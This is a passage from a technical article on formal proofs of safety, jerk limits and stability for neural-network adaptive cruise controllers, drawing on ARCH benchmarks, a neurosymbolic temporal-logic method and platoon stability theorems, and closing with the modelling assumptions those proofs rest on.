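Jerk depends on both the previous and current accelerations, so the proof has to track both. If it doesn't also track how they are related, small uncertainties in acceleration become large ones in jerk, as measurement errors do. If each acceleration is known only to within 0.2 metres per second squared, the jerk over a 0.1-second step is known only to within 4 metres per second cubed. A proof against ISO's 2010 limit of 2.5 would then fail even for a car that held its acceleration constant. The distance proof in the ARCH benchmark, by contrast, has a margin of about 15 metres.

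Settling and oscillation also take longer to appear. A proof covering only the first five seconds would miss the distance-only controller's peak overshoot, which comes at 6.8 seconds. Covering one full 13.6-second swing takes 136 control steps instead of 50, and the overestimation can grow at each step.

In another ARCH benchmark, a network has to balance a pole on a moving cart. After eight seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero for two more seconds. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in total. Only one tool proved this, in 227 seconds, and its proof covered only 40 percent of the width of each starting range. With four starting quantities, that is 2.6 percent of the original set. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make most tools' estimates too loose for a proof.

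Training can make a network easier to verify. In a robot navigation benchmark, the same verification tool took 412 seconds on an ordinarily trained network and 2.3 seconds on one trained on sets of states instead of single states. Engineers could try this for ACC, where it might also discourage abrupt changes in output between similar states.

### Turning a requirement into a network

Hashemi and colleagues offer a way to prove any requirement that signal temporal logic can express over a limited time. Their neurosymbolic method relies on the fact that a robustness value needs only margins, minimums and maximums, all of which ReLU units can calculate. For example,

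min(x, y) = y − ReLU(y − x)

The proof uses one large network built from three parts. A controller and a model of the car repeat for every time step, and a third part then calculates the robustness value of the resulting drive. Because the large network turns a starting situation directly into a robustness value, proving good behaviour means showing that its lowest possible output is above zero.

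A jerk limit would fit this method, and so would the earlier requirements to settle within a band and reverse acceleration at most once. But for ACC, Hashemi and colleagues proved a requirement about distance. If the gap falls below the safe distance, it must recover to 2 metres above that distance within three steps.

Even that recovery never happened in the proof. The starting situations come from Tran and colleagues' ACC study, and the lowest exact robustness value was 15.9 metres. The margin can't change by that much in 0.3 seconds, so the gap was always well above the safe distance.

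Hashemi and colleagues' closest example to settling is a simple linear system with two state variables, unrelated to cars. Its network had to bring the state into successively smaller regions and keep it in the last one until step 60. An ACC requirement could likewise demand smaller and smaller gap errors. They had to split the set of starting states into 25 squares. The proofs took 4.3 hours in total, and individual squares took from 6 seconds to 53 minutes.

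The faster, approximate method often can't replace the exact one. In another example, the exact method took 1,167 seconds and put the robustness value between 0.0150 and 0.0161, which proves that the requirement is met because the whole range is positive. The approximate method took 35 seconds but gave a range from −0.0319 to 0.0256, which includes zero and so doesn't show whether the requirement is met.

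For networks without ReLU units, the proof method checks only the corners of each box of starting situations and uses a limit on how fast the robustness value can change. Suppose the lowest corner value is 0.3, the value changes by at most 0.4 per unit, and the box measures 0.5 units from corner to corner. The value can then fall by no more than 0.2 inside the box, so it stays at 0.1 or above and every start in the box passes. But for general nonlinear models of a vehicle, the limits were too loose to show whether every start passes.

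### Recent proofs of stability

Other researchers prove stability by restricting the controller's design, without following each drive step by step. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports finding no earlier rigorous guarantee of string stability for neural-network controllers. Previous attempts relied on linear approximations or experiments. Its method is to train a certificate, a function whose properties imply string stability, and then verify it.

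*Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with $\ell_2$ Stability Guarantees* (2026) adds a learned correction to a conventional controller for a line of vehicles. It uses a type of network whose amplification has a known limit. Suppose the conventionally controlled car amplifies a disturbance by at most γ_d, and the network amplifies the car's deviation by at most γ_m. If γ_d × γ_m is below 1, each trip around the loop shrinks the deviation, and

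total deviation ≤ γ_d / (1 − γ_d × γ_m) × total disturbance

where "total" means the square root of the summed squares over time. With γ_d = 2 and γ_m = 0.4, the limit is ten times the disturbance. A total that stays finite rules out endless oscillation once the disturbance has died away, which none of the distance proofs does. But the car may still overshoot several times on the way, and the theorem doesn't limit its jerk. The theorem for the whole line also assumes zero initial conditions, meaning that the vehicles begin in their intended formation. It therefore covers later disturbances, not a range of starting gaps.

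### What every proof takes for granted

Each proof applies to a mathematical model of the drive, so its value on the road depends on three sets of assumptions.

The ACC proofs assume that the controller receives the correct gap and speeds. A proof can allow for measurement errors by widening the sets, but this increases the overestimation. None of these networks processes camera images. The networks in the ARCH competition have at most a thousand neurons, while Nvidia's in-car model has about two billion parameters.

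The vehicle models are simple. The ARCH equations give the car a lag of 0.5 seconds but no dead time, slope or change in load, and the invariant-set study assumes the car delivers each requested acceleration perfectly. Hashemi and colleagues replaced the equations with a network trained on 1.5 million simulated samples, so their proof holds for the car only as far as the network matches it. Small modelling choices can reverse a result. In an ARCH pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that a controller acting at intervals met the requirement, while the tool that assumes continuous control found a violation.

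The proofs differ most in what they assume about the lead vehicle. The ARCH benchmark allows one manoeuvre, moderate braking. The invariant-set study allows any acceleration within fixed limits. Lin, Verwer and Dolan let the lead vehicle brake at up to 4 metres per second squared at any time, but in their highway scenario the lead vehicle never goes slower than 22 metres per second. None of the ACC proofs includes another vehicle cutting in.

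The minimum speed matters a great deal. Suppose the car is travelling at 33 metres per second behind a vehicle doing 22, and a two-second braking rule takes over at a gap of 66 metres. If the lead vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops after 60.5 metres, so the car has 126.5 metres to stop. At the same deceleration the car needs 136 metres, so it hits the stationary vehicle at about 9 metres per second.
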